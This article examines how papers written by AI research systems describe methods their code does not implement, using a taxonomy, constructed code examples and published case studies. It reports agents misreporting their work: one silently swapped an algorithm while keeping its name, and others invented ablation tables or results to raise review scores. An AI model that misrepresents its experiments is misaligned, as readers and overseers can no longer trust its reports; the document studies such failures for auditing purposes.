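# When AI-written papers describe algorithms that their code does not implement

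## What it means for a paper and its code to disagree

An AI research system is software built on language models that proposes a research idea, writes and runs the code to test it, and writes the paper, with little or no human help. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the first widely known one, The AI Scientist, in 2024. These systems work mostly in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. A finished run produces a paper that describes a method and code that should implement it. Sometimes the paper presents a new algorithm, but the code runs an older or simpler one.

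### From idea to code to paper

AI systems often describe a method before they implement it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a later version of The AI Scientist works when it starts without human-written code. Before any code exists, one language model writes a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, with a problem, a new method and expected results. A second model then writes scripts, runs them and repairs the ones that crash. This work has four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning the hyperparameters (settings chosen before a run, such as a learning rate), carrying out the main experiments, and running ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method to measure what it contributes). After each stage a model picks the most promising script, and the next stage builds on it. Another model writes the manuscript at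 the end.

By then there are several accounts of the method: the proposal, the plan attached to each script, the notes taken along the way, and the code. Only the code determines what the experiment did, but the manuscript need not be based on it. In the 2024 version, as Sakana AI described it, the system writes a note on each plot so that the figures and notes supply "all the information required to write up the paper". If a note records a new component and a later repair removes it, the note stays unchanged. Repairs are frequent. The version that starts from a human-written template allows up to four attempts to fix each failed experiment, and one way to make a script run is to delete the part that fails.

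Other systems separate the stages further. AutoResearchClaw, which Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited in *ScientistOne*, has 23 stages, and its coding and writing stages share no representation of the method. The writing agent works from data about the experiments, without access to the program's logic, and makes up names and descriptions for the algorithm. Shared files do not always keep the code faithful to the plan. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave six agents a common folder holding the idea, the plans and the code, but the coding agent still moved toward simpler designs when the planned one proved slow or difficult.

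Human-written papers have the same kind of gap. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real cases from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce earlier papers. In one case, the paper describes a network layer that multiplies its signal by one learned number and adds another. The code first maps both numbers into the range between 0 and 1, so the layer can shrink a signal but never amplify it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute such gaps to writers who did not write the code, text simplified for readability, and code changes that never reached the manuscript. When an AI research system gives coding and writing to different agents, the writer is by design not the one who wrote the code.

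### Five types, and one constructed example

A method-code mismatch is a difference in substance between the method a paper describes and what its accompanying code does, whatever the cause. Two more terms are needed to sort the cases. A component is a separable part of a method, such as an extra loss term, a module or a search step. A baseline is the existing or simpler method against which researchers compare a new one. Mismatches then fall into five types:

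- the code omits a component;
- the component is present only as a placeholder, meaning code that carries its name but returns a fixed, random or trivial value, or that nothing ever calls;
- a different algorithm stands in the component's place;
- the baseline runs under the new method's name;
- the settings differ from those in the paper.

The following example is constructed, numbers included. A paper proposes a better way to train an image classifier. The baseline minimises L_task, the ordinary error on the labels. The new method crops the training images at random and adds a loss term, L_new, which penalises the classifier when a slight blur changes its answer:

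L = L_task + 0.1 × L_new

The paper reports 84.0% accuracy against 82.5% for the baseline and credits L_new with most of the gain. Code that matched the paper would look like this:

```
def baseline_step(model, x, y):
    return task_loss(model, x, y)

def new_step(model, x, y):
    x = crop(x)
    return task_loss(model, x, y) + 0.1 * new_loss(model, x)

def new_loss(model, x):
    return distance(model(x), model(blur(x)))
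```

**Component omitted.** The function `new_loss` exists nowhere, and the training step has lost its second term.

```
def new_step(model, x, y):
    x = crop(x)
    return task_loss(model, x, y)
```

The 84.0% may be real, but it measures the effect of cropping, so a reader who adopts the loss term because of it has no evidence that the term helps.

**Placeholder.** Now the formula survives in the code, and a quick look at the training step finds nothing wrong.

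```
def new_loss(model, x):
    return 0.5        # to do: compare with blurred image
```

Training updates the model's weights θ using the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the weights change. A constant c has zero gradient, so ∇(L_task + 0.1c) = ∇L_task, and the model learns exactly as it would without the term. A random number drawn independently of the weights also has zero gradient. The constant raises every logged loss value by 0.05, so the term appears in the log to be having an effect. An ablation on this code would also be misleading, because removing `new_loss` would change nothing about what the model learns. The paper might then report that penalising sensitivity to blur is useless, even though no run had tried it.

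**Different algorithm.** Here the term does something, but something else.

```
def new_loss(model, x):
    return sum(w**2 for w in model.weights)
```

This is weight decay, a textbook technique that keeps a model's weights small. It may well improve accuracy, and an ablation would then confirm that the term contributes. That makes substitution more misleading than omission, because the usual test of a component supports the wrong explanation. Substitution can also change which comparison the score supports. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned addition to an existing model that became a replacement for the model during coding. The score can show whether the replacement beats the original, but not whether the addition would have helped.

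The code for the new method may be complete and correct, while the script that fills in the results table runs the baseline instead and labels its results with the new method's name.

```
score["baseline"] = evaluate(train(baseline_step, seed=1))
score["ours"]     = evaluate(train(baseline_step, seed=2))
```

Both rows come from the same method with different random starting points, so the 1.5-point gap between them is due to chance. No part of the proposal, including cropping, has been tested. Omitting a method's only new component gives the same result, so an auditor could file such a case under either heading.

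**Different settings.** The component works as described but at another strength.

```
return task_loss(model, x, y) + 0.001 * new_loss(model, x)
```

The new term now has a hundredth of its stated weight. The broad idea may still hold, but the recommendation to use 0.1 is no longer supported, and a reader who follows it could get a worse classifier than the baseline. Trehan and Chopra saw a coding agent set its own hyperparameters instead of looking up the planned ones. The data can also differ from what the paper describes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), found that the two systems they examined sometimes generated synthetic data or used only part of a supplied dataset, and left this out of the papers.

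Baumgärtner and Gurevych make an exception for hyperparameters. A default value that differs from the paper's does not count as a disagreement if a user can set the paper's value through a configuration file or the command line. This is reasonable for software meant for reuse, but too lenient for judging a reported score, because the score came from the value used in that particular run.

### Neighbouring cases

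Every paper leaves things out, and a harmless simplification is not a mismatch. Programmers routinely add a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and nobody expects the paper to mention it. Auditors classify the many cases between a harmless omission and a substituted algorithm differently. Meng and colleagues count a paper as misaligned only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. *Dude* (2026), a multi-agent system that looks for discrepancies between papers and code, has a label for partial matches, where the code is weaker, narrower or more conditional than the text, and its final report groups these with outright contradictions. Suppose the code in the example applied L_new only during the last tenth of training. That would be a conflict under *Dude*'s definitions, but probably not a misalignment under Meng and colleagues' rule. Rates measured under the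 two rules are therefore not comparable.

Whether bugs count as disagreements is also disputed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude them because they consider a bug independent of the scientific description. But a misplaced bracket that makes `new_loss` return zero has the same effect on the model and the reader as a placeholder, so a definition that doesn't depend on the cause has to include it.

Reporting a number that no run produced is a different fault from describing a method that the code does not implement. If the code matches the paper line by line, but every log shows 82.6% and the paper prints 84.0%, the method section is accurate and the result is wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) discusses a related error, the misattributed number, which appears in the outputs but measures something other than what the paper says it does. Checking that a value appears somewhere in the logs will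 not catch this error. A misattributed number can come from a correct experiment and a slip in the writing, whereas running the baseline under the new method's name makes the experiment itself wrong. An invented number and a mismatch with the code occur together when a script contains a line such as `accuracy = 0.84`, because no experiment produced the figure and the code lacks the evaluation that the paper describes.

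Poor performance is not a mismatch either. If the faithful version of the example reached 81% and the paper reported 81%, the text and code would agree, and the reader would learn that the idea failed. Wang and colleagues explicitly say that neither a negative result nor a design change documented in the paper is a mismatch.

The word "fabrication" can also mislead. In disputes over research misconduct, it usually implies that someone made things up on purpose. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), a framework for auditing AI-written papers, uses "fabrications" for discrepancies between the described method and the code, or between reported results and those obtained by running the code. This definition doesn't require intent, and it is broader than method-code mismatch because it includes wrong numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond the Text* that an agent might produce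 an inconsistency intentionally or by accident, for instance through a planning error or an unfinished implementation, and that inconsistencies "do not necessarily imply malicious intent". Comparing the text with the code can show that they differ, but cannot by itself show why.

### Why a correct score is not enough

Auditors check a paper against its code in two ways. In code inspection, which some audits call static analysis, they read the code alongside the paper but don't run it. In re-execution, they run the released code again to see whether it produces the reported numbers.

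Re-execution is the stricter test of a paper's numbers, but it would catch almost none of the five types of disagreement above. Running the weight-decay version of the example again would give about 84.0%, because the code would still contain the substituted term. The versions with the omitted component, the placeholder and the altered weight would also reproduce their scores, as would the mislabelled baseline if the script fixed its random seeds. A score supports the described method only if the code that produced it implements that method. Baumgärtner and Gurevych make this point about machine-written code, noting that it can run without error and perform well while implementing a fundamentally different method from the one in the paper.

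A careful reader, human or automated, can find all five by inspecting both the paper and the code. Simple scripts can do part of this work. *VeriLoop* (2026) includes one that parses each code file and searches for six suspicious patterns, among them fixed lists of numbers assigned to a metric, mock data used when the real data fail to load, and metric functions that are never called. This search takes little compute and doesn't require running untrusted code. But it would miss the weight-decay function, which is sound code and wrong only because it doesn't match the paper. Access to the code helps both human and automated reviewers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah report in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that adding it made faults easier to detect, especially incorrect implementations.

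Inspection cannot show that the code in the folder produced the number in the paper. An agent may have edited the script after the reported run, or copied the score from an earlier version. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that neither inspection nor re-execution is enough alone, and their own auditing system uses both. Re-execution requires datasets, trained models and computing time that the auditor may not have. When those are missing and no log survives, the claim is unverifiable, because the auditor can neither confirm nor refute it from the remaining code and records. Wang and colleagues distinguish such claims from confirmed mismatches, since a lost log is not evidence that the code did something else.

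## The first AI Scientist papers and their developers' own corrections

Sakana AI and its university partners, who built the AI Scientist, reported the earliest well-documented mismatches. They published criticism of their system's papers alongside the relevant code, and two of those papers show in detail how text and code can differ. The two papers date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, wrote the code for both. Two examples cannot show how often mismatches occur, which later audits tried to measure.

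### Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising (2024)

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the idea, code and text of one paper by the first version of the system, which they chose as a representative sample. They call it "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", after its idea, though the manuscript's title begins *DualScale Diffusion*. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The data here are points in a plane that form a circle, a line, two crescents or a dinosaur. A good model must capture both the overall shape and the fine detail, and the manuscript proposes to split that work between two branches of the network.

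The global branch receives the noisy point x, which has two coordinates. The local branch receives an upscaled version made of four numbers,

x_up = Wx + b,

where W and b are learned. A small third network looks at the current denoising step t and produces two weights that sum to 1. The model's estimate of the noise is then

ε(x, t) = w₁(t) · ε_global(x, t) + w₂(t) · ε_local(x_up, t).

The code has both branches, the weights and an upscaling layer that turns two numbers into four. But it passes only two of the four on. Stripped to its essentials, it does this:

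```
x_up  = upscale(x)                         # 2 numbers in, 4 out
local = local_branch(x_up[0], x_up[1], t)  # x_up[2], x_up[3] unused
```

Lu and colleagues point out that the layer therefore effectively keeps the input two-dimensional. The half of W that produces the unused numbers gets no gradient, so it is never trained. The local branch receives the same point as the global branch, only stretched, turned or shifted, so its input is no more local. Using all four numbers would have matched the text, but the explanation might still have been wrong, since all four are linear combinations of the same two coordinates.

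The developers checked the main results against the logs and found an exact match. On the dinosaur dataset, the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generated points are from the true distribution, fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a reduction of 12.8%. But the mismatch puts the reason for the gain in doubt. Lu and colleagues think the network resembles a mixture of experts, a common design that combines several subnetworks, with another part of the model deciding how much each contributes. They add that the branches might still have specialised in global and local features, because the weights shift during denoising, but that this claim needs more rigorous study.

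The manuscript's own results table gives further reason for doubt. With both weights fixed at 0.5, the dinosaur score was 0.820, better than any version with adaptive weights. None of the listed runs kept the second branch but removed the upscaling, and none compared the design with a single larger network. Training time roughly doubled, from about 37 to 75 seconds, so extra capacity is an obvious alternative explanation.

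The walk-through confirms two smaller faults in the experimental details. The manuscript lists the graphics processor as an NVIDIA V100, but the experiments used H100s, a newer model. It also gives a version number for PyTorch, the software library behind the code, which the system guessed. Neither fault affects the KL scores, but a reader would assume the training times were measured on a V100. The manuscript also presents a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 on the crescents as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better.

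The upscaling error is easy to miss. In the same walk-through, Lu and colleagues praise the manuscript's precise mathematical description and say that the code matches the experimental plan, which is true for almost every part of the method. The system's automated reviewer requested more detail on how upscaling affects the local branch, but it works from the text of the PDF and did not have the code, which contained the answer.

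Another paper in the same collection, *StyleFusion*, may have a more serious problem. It adds a "style adapter" to a small language model, along with a loss term that depends on style labels. The manuscript omits the source of the labels, and the developers report that the code appears to assign them at random at every training step. Random labels contain no information about style, so such a loss could not teach the model to distinguish styles. The developers suspect that the method may work simply because it adds parameters.

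In their list of limitations, the developers warn more generally that the system may implement an idea incorrectly, that this "can be difficult to catch", and that users should check the code by hand before trusting the results. A second model that checks for coding errors might partly help. A few faulty implementations of language-model ideas improved the score because they leaked information about upcoming text into the prediction, which made the text look easier to predict. An early version of the writing prompt always required ablations, and when the system had run none, it sometimes invented the whole table. The developers say they fixed this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed.

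### Compositional Regularization (2025)

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built AI Scientist-v2, which no longer needs a human-written code template, and submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One of them, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. It studies compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network takes a short arithmetic expression such as 3+4 and has to predict the result.

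The network has three parts. An embedding layer looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each symbol. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, takes in these embeddings and updates its hidden state, a running summary of everything read so far. An output layer turns the last hidden state into the answer. To this standard design the paper adds a penalty on the mean squared difference between successive hidden states:

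L_comp = 1/(T−1) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖², summed from t = 1 to T−1

L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp

Here T is the number of symbols, h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ is normally 0.1. The paper's rationale is that small steps between hidden states push the model towards "additive representations", a simple form of compositionality. The paper reports that the penalty did not improve generalisation and sometimes made it worse.

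The developers wrote next to the formula in an annotated copy of the paper that e_t, for embeddings, would be better than h_t. Their code review shows that the training loop stores the embedding layer's output in a variable named `hidden_states` and passes it to the penalty function. The function computes differences between successive entries, as the formula requires, so anyone who checked only the function and its variable names would conclude that the code was right.

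The two quantities behave very differently in an LSTM. Leaving out the network's internal memory cell, one can write

e_t = lookup(symbol t)

h_t = LSTM(e_t, h_{t−1})

An embedding depends on one symbol, whereas a hidden state depends on that symbol and everything before it. The expressions 3+4 and 3*4 end with the same embedding, that of the digit 4. Their final hidden states must differ, because the output layer has to get 7 from one and 12 from the other. How the parts combine can therefore show up in the hidden states but not in the embeddings. For 3+4, the penalty in the code comes to

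½ · (‖e₊ − e₃‖² + ‖e₄ − e₊‖²).

The penalty pulls the embeddings of digits and operators towards each other, and 4+3 gets the same penalty as 3+4. The LSTM's weights do not appear in the expression, so the penalty gives them no gradient and can affect them only through changes to the embeddings. The network can also lower the penalty to a hundredth of its value, without changing any hidden state or answer, if every embedding shrinks to a tenth and the LSTM's input weights grow tenfold.

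The paper shows the penalty falling as λ rises and takes this as a sign that the term enforces compositionality, but the penalty is on embeddings, so its fall need not reflect any change in the hidden states. The experiment tested whether making neighbouring embeddings similar helps with arithmetic and found no benefit, which is not evidence against smoothing hidden states.

Yamada and colleagues treat the problem mainly as vague and potentially misleading wording. Replacing h with e would make the formula match the code, but the paper's rationale would still be about representations that the penalty barely affects. They also suggest applying the penalty to the LSTM's hidden states as an additional experiment, which is the experiment the paper describes.

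Emmy Liu, a language-model researcher, thought the idea failed under either reading. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, a 2025 post on her blog Idle Words, she grants that limiting jumps in the hidden state might make sense for idioms, where the meaning shifts suddenly at the end of a phrase. But she points out that a hidden state that never changed would incur no penalty and would not depend on the input at all, which is the opposite of compositionality. In a margin note she adds that 3+400 ought to move the hidden state more than 3+4 does. She writes that the embedding version makes "even less sense".

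A penalty can be useful even if a useless solution minimizes it. Weight decay is lowest when all weights are zero, but it works because the main loss keeps the weights from shrinking that far. Liu's broader objection, that nothing in the paper explains why smaller steps should produce compositional structure, is harder to answer and would stand even if the code had matched the text.

The code review also found that test expressions appeared in the training set, although the paper describes its 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times, using addition and multiplication, and found that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The function they print suggests that the overlap was worse. It draws two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, so two operators allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 expressions. Any given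 expression has about a 0.2% chance of being absent from 1,000 random training draws, so almost every test expression would also be in the training set. The lower figure probably comes from counting repeated expressions once, since 200 draws from 162 possibilities contain about 115 distinct expressions, which is 57% of 200.

Since the paper is about how well networks handle unseen combinations, this mismatch is arguably more serious than the one in the penalty. Even a correct penalty on hidden states would have been tested largely on familiar sums. Rerunning the code did not expose either fault. When the developers reran a variant with an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on particular symbols, it again scored 100%, against 85% for the plain LSTM, though the paper had called the two similar. With numbers from 10 to 19, the scores fell to 56% and 0% respectively, and the developers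 concluded that the original task had been too easy.

The annotations list several smaller discrepancies in the settings. The paper mentions an activation function that the code does not use, gives a dropout rate of 0.2 where the code has 0.3, and lists penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7 where the code has 0.01. It also refers to nested expressions, which the dataset did not contain.

### How much code the system changed

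Outside researchers soon ran the first AI Scientist. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave it a template for a simple film recommender and asked it for ways to save energy. Of the twelve ideas tried, including two from the researchers, five failed because of coding errors and seven led to manuscripts.

Beel and colleagues write in their abstract that each iteration added only 8% more characters to the code on average. In their detailed figures, only the first iteration added that much, with 529 characters on top of a template of 6,260. The next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21. The code grew by about 13% in total, which they take as a sign of limited adaptability.

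Beel and colleagues show one case in which the code did not fully implement the idea. Cross-validation estimates a model's performance by splitting the data into parts, or folds, and training repeatedly with a different fold held out each time. The "e-fold" variant is meant to save computation by adjusting the number of folds, e. The plan was to try values from 2 to 5, but the code kept e at 2, so the adjustment that defines the method was missing. The system also did not rerun the ordinary version for comparison, and e-fold appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible by design. They compare the code with the plan, so whether this was also a method-code mismatch depends on how the manuscript described the experiment.

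The size of an edit is a poor guide to such failures. The e-fold code had the second-largest first edit of the seven, at 818 characters, and still lacked the essential step. A small edit can be complete, because the template already loads the data, trains the model and measures the error, and a new loss term may need only a line or two. Correcting the penalty in *Compositional Regularization* would also take very few characters. The measure is also a net change in length, so replacing an algorithm with another of equal length would register as zero. Edit size is informative mainly at the extreme, when a paper presents a new algorithm and the code has not changed at all.

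As more direct evidence, Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented results in four of the seven manuscripts, including discrepancies in hyperparameters. The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but did not detect the flawed experiments. The evaluation used one small dataset, one template and GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, so the proportions may not hold in other settings.

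### What the developers and the reviewers could see

In their 2026 *Nature* article, the system's developers, Lu and colleagues, list "incorrect implementations of the main idea" and errors in experimental implementation among its common failures, but do not say how often either occurs. Sakana AI also wrote in its announcement of the article that the system can struggle with complex code.

The article also describes how the three workshop papers were chosen. The developers filtered the output at each stage, partly by whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the proposed idea. *Compositional Regularization* passed that check. Its original proposal called for a "compositional regularization term" without saying which part of the network the term should act on, so a penalty on embeddings could count as a correct implementation. This made the check weaker than comparing the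 code with the formula in the finished paper.

The workshop reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the developers withdrew the paper after review, as agreed in advance, and the organisers never gave it a meta-review, which could still have led to rejection.

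The manuscript had no code appendix; Yamada and colleagues later recommended adding one. The reviewer who gave it a 7 described the method as penalising large changes in the hidden state and sensibly asked for more intuition about why that should help, but the code had not run that experiment. An attentive reader could have spotted some problems from the manuscript alone. One figure contradicts the text on the attention variant, and 1,000 training examples is a suspiciously large number for sums like 3+4. Neither point appears in the two reviews that the developers were allowed to publish. But readers could not have learned from the manuscript that the penalty acted on embeddings, because its formula uses h and only a line in the training loop showed otherwise.

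## How mismatches arise during a research run

A finished paper and its code rarely show when the two diverged. For instance, the penalty on embeddings in *Compositional Regularization* could have started as a coding mistake or as a reasonable reading of a vague proposal. Plans, logs and intermediate files can sometimes show what happened, and three research groups have published accounts of runs for which they had these records.

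### How a tree search disappeared

Trehan and Chopra tried four times to produce a machine learning paper. Their six agents, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled ideas, plans, evaluation and outlines. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote and ran the experiments and turned the outline into a paper. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

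Trehan and Chopra call the coding agent's retreat to simpler designs implementation drift, and it occurred in all three failures. Their best-documented case began with a plan to combine world models with tree search. A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an action. Tree search uses such predictions to look ahead along many branching sequences of actions before choosing one. The planned method, S-DTS, would have made the search differentiable, so that gradients from planning errors could pass back through it and improve the world model where its predictions mattered most. It was meant for environments with an element of chance, such as icy ground where a step north may end in a slide sideways.

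The training run was too slow. The planner handled one situation at a time, but the training loop supplied them in batches, which multiplied the work by the batch size. After an hour the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and it hit the time limits of Modal, the cloud service it ran on. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error in the method. Instead of working around the limits, it rewrote the training script with an actor-critic approach, a standard design in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It kept the script's name, `train_s_dts.py`, and wrote that the change "preserved the project's core 'joint optimization' idea". That was partly true because some joint training remained, but the new script no longer included the tree search.

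The evaluation agent noticed the mismatch, called the name "Stochastic-DTS" a misnomer for the algorithm in the code, and recommended documenting the change openly. The project never became a paper, so the drift misled no readers. But both the new method and the baseline almost never failed on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must avoid holes. A paper written from the original plan could have reported that tree search brings no benefit there, even though the experiment had not used tree search.

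The problem began before the timeout, with the plan. It included a search depth of 50,000 and a limit of six hours on one graphics processor, even though researchers who commented on the idea had warned about how much computation it would need. Trehan and Chopra consider this plan infeasible. The coding agent could therefore either report failure or build something else, and it had instructions to produce a working experiment.

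A second failed project lost its main idea in a single command. World models often learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. The plan was to compare images through CLIP, a pretrained model that turns pictures into lists of numbers reflecting their content, so that the world model would learn what matters in a scene. The coding agent put a `.detach()` call in the CLIP step. In PyTorch this command keeps a value but stops gradients from passing back through it. A simplified sketch of the effect:

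```
image    = decoder(state)
features = clip(image).detach()            # gradient stops here
loss     = distance(features, clip(frame))
```

The loss still has a plausible value, but like the constant placeholder in the constructed example, it gives the decoder no gradient. Here the agent had written the component and then disconnected it, perhaps by mistake. The agent also replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part that estimates how good actions are had nothing to learn from.

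During the run, an agent announced that the hypothesis was "successfully validated" because the new method matched the baseline. Trehan and Chopra attribute such verdicts to agents reading the experiment's summary files instead of the raw logs. The formal evaluation, however, rated the fidelity of the implementation as low and found that the baseline itself scored 95% below established results. An evaluation agent can therefore catch drift, but its verdict depends heavily on which files it reads.

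In the remaining failure, about cooperation in the card game Hanabi, the agent had to fit a complex method into one Python file. On two runs it wrote a simplified version and said so in a comment, in one case calling the code a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation". Readers of the paper learn about the simplification only if the writing agent mentions it.

The accepted paper properly disclosed that its code departed from the standard method. It tested whether semantic entropy could detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly. The detector failed, and an agent responsible for revisions changed the project into a study of why. The abstract states that the code uses a variant based on embeddings, adapted from an earlier method.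 One reviewer listed the difference from the standard version as a limitation, which was possible only because the paper had mentioned it. But Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea partly because it was easy to implement, and people helped edit the text, so the paper's success is weak evidence that the system had learned to avoid drift.

### When the writing agent has the code

Some mismatches may arise because the writing agent never sees the code, but others arise even when it does. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives its writing agent the final code and tells it to base the method section on that code. The system starts from a published paper and its software, and Claude Code looks for an improvement. Once a first version runs, Claude Code has up to 50 more trials to beat the original method's score. The developers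 generated six new papers from each of three base papers, then selected one from each set of six after checking the text, results and code.

Searching for a higher score led the coding agent to write invalid code. One base paper is about GL-MCM, a method for detecting images that belong to none of a given set of classes. The test program conventionally feeds in familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that normalised values within each batch, so the score of a dog photo depended on the other images processed with it. Because every batch contained only one kind of image, its statistics carried information about whether its images were familiar. The apparent gain could vanish in normal use, where the two kinds arrive mixed.

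This is primarily an experimental error. It becomes a method-code mismatch if the manuscript defines a score S(x) for a single image x while the code computes S(x, B), which depends on the batch B as well. Miyai and colleagues don't say how the manuscripts from these trials described the score. They caught the problem because they knew the field, and they report that none of the three selected papers uses a method that leaks test data. They expect such errors to persist even as coding agents improve.

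The writing agent introduced a different fault when it revised the manuscript in response to an AI reviewer's comments. When the reviewer flagged too few ablations, the agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The manuscript then described experiments that no code implemented. The developers explicitly banned inventing data and gave the agent structured summaries of every real experiment. They found the summaries particularly important because the agent tended to ignore the ban when it had too little real material to report.

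Some faults survived even in the selected papers, which the developers published with their own notes in the margins. One of these papers tries to detect whether a language model saw a given text during training. The original method gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score s_t and averages the lowest scores. The new one takes a weighted average instead:

score = Σ w_t s_t / Σ w_t

w_t = w_residual × w_position × w_multiscale

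The first weight depends on how far a token's score departs from the local trend, and the second favours tokens near the start. The third looks for departures at several scales, and the paper's subtitle includes the term "Multi-Scale". According to the margin note, the code includes this analysis as an option, but the experiment did not use it, so the third weight was effectively 1 throughout. In the paper's best result, the detection score rose from 68.4% to 70.0%. The position weight alone reached 69.1%, and the remaining 0.9 points cannot have come from multi-scale analysis.

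Access to the code may even have contributed to this error. A writing agent that found the multi-scale function could describe it accurately without realising that it was switched off. Miyai and colleagues blame the coding agent's many edits to improve the score, which left the code harder to follow. To describe the method correctly, the writing agent would have needed to know which functions and settings the reported run had used.

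Another selected paper, *Nuisance-Prompt Tuning*, misdescribes an ablation. It trains an image classifier with extra loss terms for the background, whose weights fall from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. The paper reports that fixing both weights at 0.25 lowered the detection score from 93.0% to 92.1%, and concludes that a changing weight is better than a constant one. But the code for this test reversed the schedule instead of fixing the weights, so the drop suggests that early emphasis is better than late emphasis and does not support the paper's conclusion. According to the notes, the paper also gives the number of training images per class as 16 when it was 1, and claims to have tried an alternative scoring method that the system never ran.

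Before each revision, a prompt told the agent to check the manuscript against the code and result files, giving a mismatched dropout rate as an example. The same prompt told the agent to make claims more compelling instead of flagging them as overstated. The instructions for revising the text banned invented results, but suggested that the agent first try to present a missing experiment as a strength or a deliberate choice. Miyai and colleagues did not test whether these conflicting instructions weakened the check. Automated review scores were a poor substitute for the check, since two rejected versions of *Nuisance-Prompt Tuning* scored higher than the chosen one but contained more false numbers and claims.

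### Two projects without misrepresented experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much less misreporting in two longer runs. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and asked original authors to review the results. One question was whether adjusting a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for graphics processors.

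Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code that the agents committed. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make their conclusions more attractive. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In the personality project, the agent compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's main claim. The agents also supplied a script for reproducing every reported result.

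During the runs, the main agent delegated parts of the work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent had been instructed to double-check their work and caught all five cases, so none reached the final draft.

The papers were still poor, and the reviewers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents relied on hand-picked or synthetic data and gave up on their more ambitious ideas early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half their budget for model calls, exceeded the page limit, and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats. The tabular-data agent failed to build a good detector from the model's internal signals and then argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". The agent also drifted from its assignment,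 but it changed the research question openly instead of attaching the old method's name to new code.

In his review, Nguyen found that the main text and the appendix describe different detectors. In the main text, alarms come from a statistical test borrowed from earlier work, but in the appendix they come from a simple threshold on the drop in the model's confidence. He asked which one had produced a results table. At most one description can be right for that table, so the manuscript may contain a method-code mismatch despite the clean audit. The audit looked for misrepresentation that supported a more attractive conclusion, and an agent can describe its method inconsistently without doing that.

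Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and Codex coding framework. That agent spent its entire model budget in just over two days and also failed to make a new contribution. But it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

### What the logs can say about causes

Logs are good evidence about individual cases. In the tree-search project, the agent did the rewrite after a slow run and gave efficiency as its reason, a sequence that is hard to explain without the time limit. The evidence about the `.detach()` call is weaker because its effect is clear but the reason for adding it is not. The developers blamed messy code for the multi-scale weight mismatch, but this was their judgement after the fact.

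Unlike a finished paper, the logs also show separately why the code departed from the plan and why nobody corrected the text. Time limits and the pursuit of a higher score can explain the departure, but whether the text gets corrected depends on later checks. The evaluation agent flagged the missing tree search, and the main agent in the tabular-data and personality projects caught its subagents' errors. The Jr. AI Scientist's checks missed the unused multi-scale weight, and its developers found it only by comparing the selected paper with the code themselves.

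The three studies can't show whether double-checking made the difference or whether newer models are more honest, because they differ in too many other ways. Jr. AI Scientist had to beat a baseline before it could proceed, while Opus 4.8 could write up a negative result. Trehan and Chopra's agents had much tighter time limits than the six-day projects. The models, prompts, tasks and amount of human editing also differed. Trehan and Chopra say they did not test their design changes separately and cannot tell which change led to the one success.

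The studies also give little evidence of how often mismatches occur. They cover four ideas, three selected papers and two research questions with one repeat, and in each case the researchers chose what to run or publish. To estimate the effect of time pressure, researchers would need to run the same plan many times with the same model, under both short and long time limits, and compare each paper with the code behind its results. None of the three groups did this.

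## The public code audits of Agents4Science 2025

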